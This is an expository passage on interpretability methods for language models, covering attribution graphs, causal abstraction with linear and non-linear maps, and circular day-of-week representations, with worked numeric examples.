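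Searching for a circuit of features doesn't require anyone to choose a concept in advance. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions but had learned from data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person read through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task. Accuracy on balanced data rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and further training raised it to 93.1%. A researcher using a difference in means would have had to suspect gender first to get the same result.

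### How to build an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Because an SAE describes what an activation contains but not how an MLP computes its output, they trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the MLPs using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from the residual stream along one direction at one layer and writes along other directions to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones.

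An attribution graph describes how these features produce the next token of one prompt:

1. The researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder and add error terms, so that the activations and the output exactly match the original model's on this prompt. They hold the attention weights and the normalisation scales at their original values.
2. They make a node for each token embedding, active feature, error term and likely next token.
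3. They calculate the connection from each source s to each target t as A = a_s w, where a_s is the source's activation and w is how strongly the target responds to what the source writes.
4. They prune the graph, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. They label the remaining features by hand, group similar ones, and test the result by suppressing groups in the original model.

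Because everything between two features is now linear, a feature's input is the sum of the contributions from its sources. A source with activation 3, connected by a weight of 0.5, contributes 1.5. If the other sources together contribute −0.4, the feature receives 1.1 and is active if that exceeds its threshold. Researchers use the same decomposition to list which heads and MLPs write along a single direction, but the graph applies it to every active feature at once.

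For "36+59=", the graph shows several parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and another works out the last digit from features that respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. They warn against reading too much into this, since suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

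The graph also suggests a reason for the benchmark's weak results on arithmetic. Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that represents whether to carry a one, because that is how people learn to add, and found at most weak evidence of it. If Gemma and Llama add similarly to Haiku, they may not have such a variable. A search that starts from a chosen concept can fail without showing what the model does instead.

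A graph is a hypothesis about the original model. When the largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model replaced the MLPs, without error terms, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. When the researchers made the same change to the original and the replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over later layers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates these graphs for open-weights models, so other researchers can run such checks.

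### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they show what information heads move but not why the heads attend where they do. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to this prediction but doesn't show that a head attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

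The omission is more serious for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph attributes Haiku's answer, "B", to a feature that responds to text after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model identified the right option. DAS did well at this on the benchmark, where it found a variable for the position of the right answer. A graph would presumably also omit the name-position signal, because that signal acts through the Name Movers' queries. But DAS doesn't show which components compute a variable or read it.

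The transcoder may also divide a concept more finely than a researcher wants. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each feature covered only some of the prompts, and larger transcoders had even narrower features. A difference in means would average over these features and return a single direction, which is more convenient but could hide real distinctions. The researchers deal with this by grouping features by hand, so they too are choosing the concept.

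Attribution graphs show only active features by default. In Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them, so explaining why the model answers a question requires explaining why the "can't answer" features are inactive. To find such inactive features, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Most searches for a direction also begin with pairs of contrasting prompts.

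### Causal abstraction

The benchmark's variable track is based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, the researcher assigns each variable in the algorithm to a place in the network, and the network implements the algorithm if changing the network at any of those places has the same effect as changing the matching variable.

Suppose an algorithm adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If an experimenter sets the carry variable to zero, its value for 30 + 47, the algorithm answers 32 instead of 42. The experimenter then copies the supposed carry features from the network's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25. If the network also answers 32, the result supports the match between the algorithm and the network.

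An invertible map φ specifies where the variable is. It rewrites an activation h as two parts, z for the variable and r for everything else. The altered activation is

h′ = φ⁻¹(z from the source prompt, r from the base prompt)

If φ leaves the activation unchanged, the formula swaps neurons. If φ is a rotation, it swaps projections onto directions, as in DAS. When z is a single number, the formula reduces to directional patching.

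Causal abstraction thus describes directions and circuits in the same terms. A direction corresponds to one variable at one place in the network, and a circuit specifies which places pass information to each other. A complete account would match every variable in the algorithm to part of the circuit, in an order that fits the network's layers, and predict what happens when several variables are changed together. In the six cases, researchers mostly tested one variable at a time.

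### When the map can be non-linear

The definition does not require φ to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that without a restriction of this kind, the definition rules out almost nothing.

For example, suppose a network receives two inputs, x and y, each either 1 or −1, and must output whether they are equal. At some layer, the activation is (x, y), and the network compares the inputs later. Let φ(x, y) = (x, xy). This map is invertible on the four possible activations, and its second coordinate is 1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they aren't. Take (1, 1) as the base and (−1, 1) as the source. Copying the source's second coordinate, −1, into the base and undoing the map gives (1, −1), and the network outputs "different". This is what should happen if the layer had already compared the inputs. The test succeeds for every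 pair of base and source even though φ, not the layer, computes the comparison.

No rotation could produce a direction that separates equal inputs from unequal ones, because the two activations for equal inputs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average to (0, 0), and so do the two for unequal inputs.

Sutter and colleagues prove a general version. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no two inputs produce the same activation at any layer, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible answer, that the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the layers, and that the network solves the task. Under these conditions, a suitable φ exists for any algorithm that also solves the task. Roughly, each activation comes from only one input, so φ can compute any variable from it, and the inverse map can then return an activation that leads to the required answer.

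The theorem guarantees that the map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data. The experiments show that learning it can be easy. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like the one about Mary and John, with an algorithm whose only internal variable is the order of the names. With a non-linear φ, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In another task, the model must decide whether two pairs of inputs are of the same type (both equal or both unequal). There, accuracy for one algorithm stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the map's limited capacity.

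In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, by contrast, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to 100% only at the end. So a linear match is at least evidence that training has put the information into a form that a rotation can isolate. Requiring the map to be linear also limits how much of the computation the map itself can do.

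Finding a direction that changes a model's answer doesn't show that the model uses that direction. With a linear search, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP with random weights that still changed the trained model's answer. Limiting the search to linear methods doesn't single out one algorithm either, because several may make the same predictions for all the interventions tested. When a linear search fails, the variable may still be there in another form, a possibility Mueller and colleagues mention for carrying in arithmetic. The gains from non-linear DAS on the benchmark are therefore hard to interpret without controls, such as running the same method on a model with random weights.

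### Concepts laid out on a circle

Some concepts are linear in the sense that a rotation can isolate them, but they take more than one direction to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE features that point in similar directions and examined the space each group spans. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found planes where the days of the week, or the months of the year, lie in order around a circle.

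Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, starting with Monday. Each day's first coordinate is the cosine of its angle, and its second is the sine.

| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
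| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The projection onto the Monday direction is the first coordinate, which is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. If an experimenter copies Tuesday's projection into the activation for Friday, the result is (0.62, −0.43), which lies inside the circle and is closest to Sunday.

The same problem arises for any direction. If a direction has angle φ, a point at angle θ has the projection cos(θ − φ), so points equally far from the direction on either side have the same projection. With only seven days, some directions avoid exact ties. But moving forward one day would still raise the projection for some days and lower it for others, so no fixed shift along the direction could mean "one day later". On the circle, moving forward by an angle δ is a rotation:

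cos(θ + δ) = cos θ cos δ − sin θ sin δ

The new first coordinate depends on both old ones, so a model that counts days this way needs the whole plane. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for arithmetic with days and months.

Strictly, a feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they varied independently, because each could then have its own direction. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are irreducible, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

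Engels and colleagues point out that the sparsity penalty discourages an SAE from describing a circle with two features that are active together, so it tends to learn many features spread around the circle. A sparse feature circuit could then show separate nodes for Monday and Tuesday even though the model represents the day of the week as one circular variable. DAS can find the plane containing the circle if the researcher allows it two dimensions.

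Researchers still disagree about how meaningful the circle itself is. Engels and colleagues found that early times of day move the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, and concluded that the circle represents continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and an irrelevant phrase such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much as clock times did. When they moved the activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

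They also steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the circle hardly changed the predicted hour. They then took the difference between late and early times and kept only the part that lies outside the circle. Moving the activation just as far along that part changed the prediction by one to two hours. The main axis for clock time is almost perpendicular to the plane of the days, at 88 degrees, so the same activation represents the day in a plane and the hour mostly along a separate direction.
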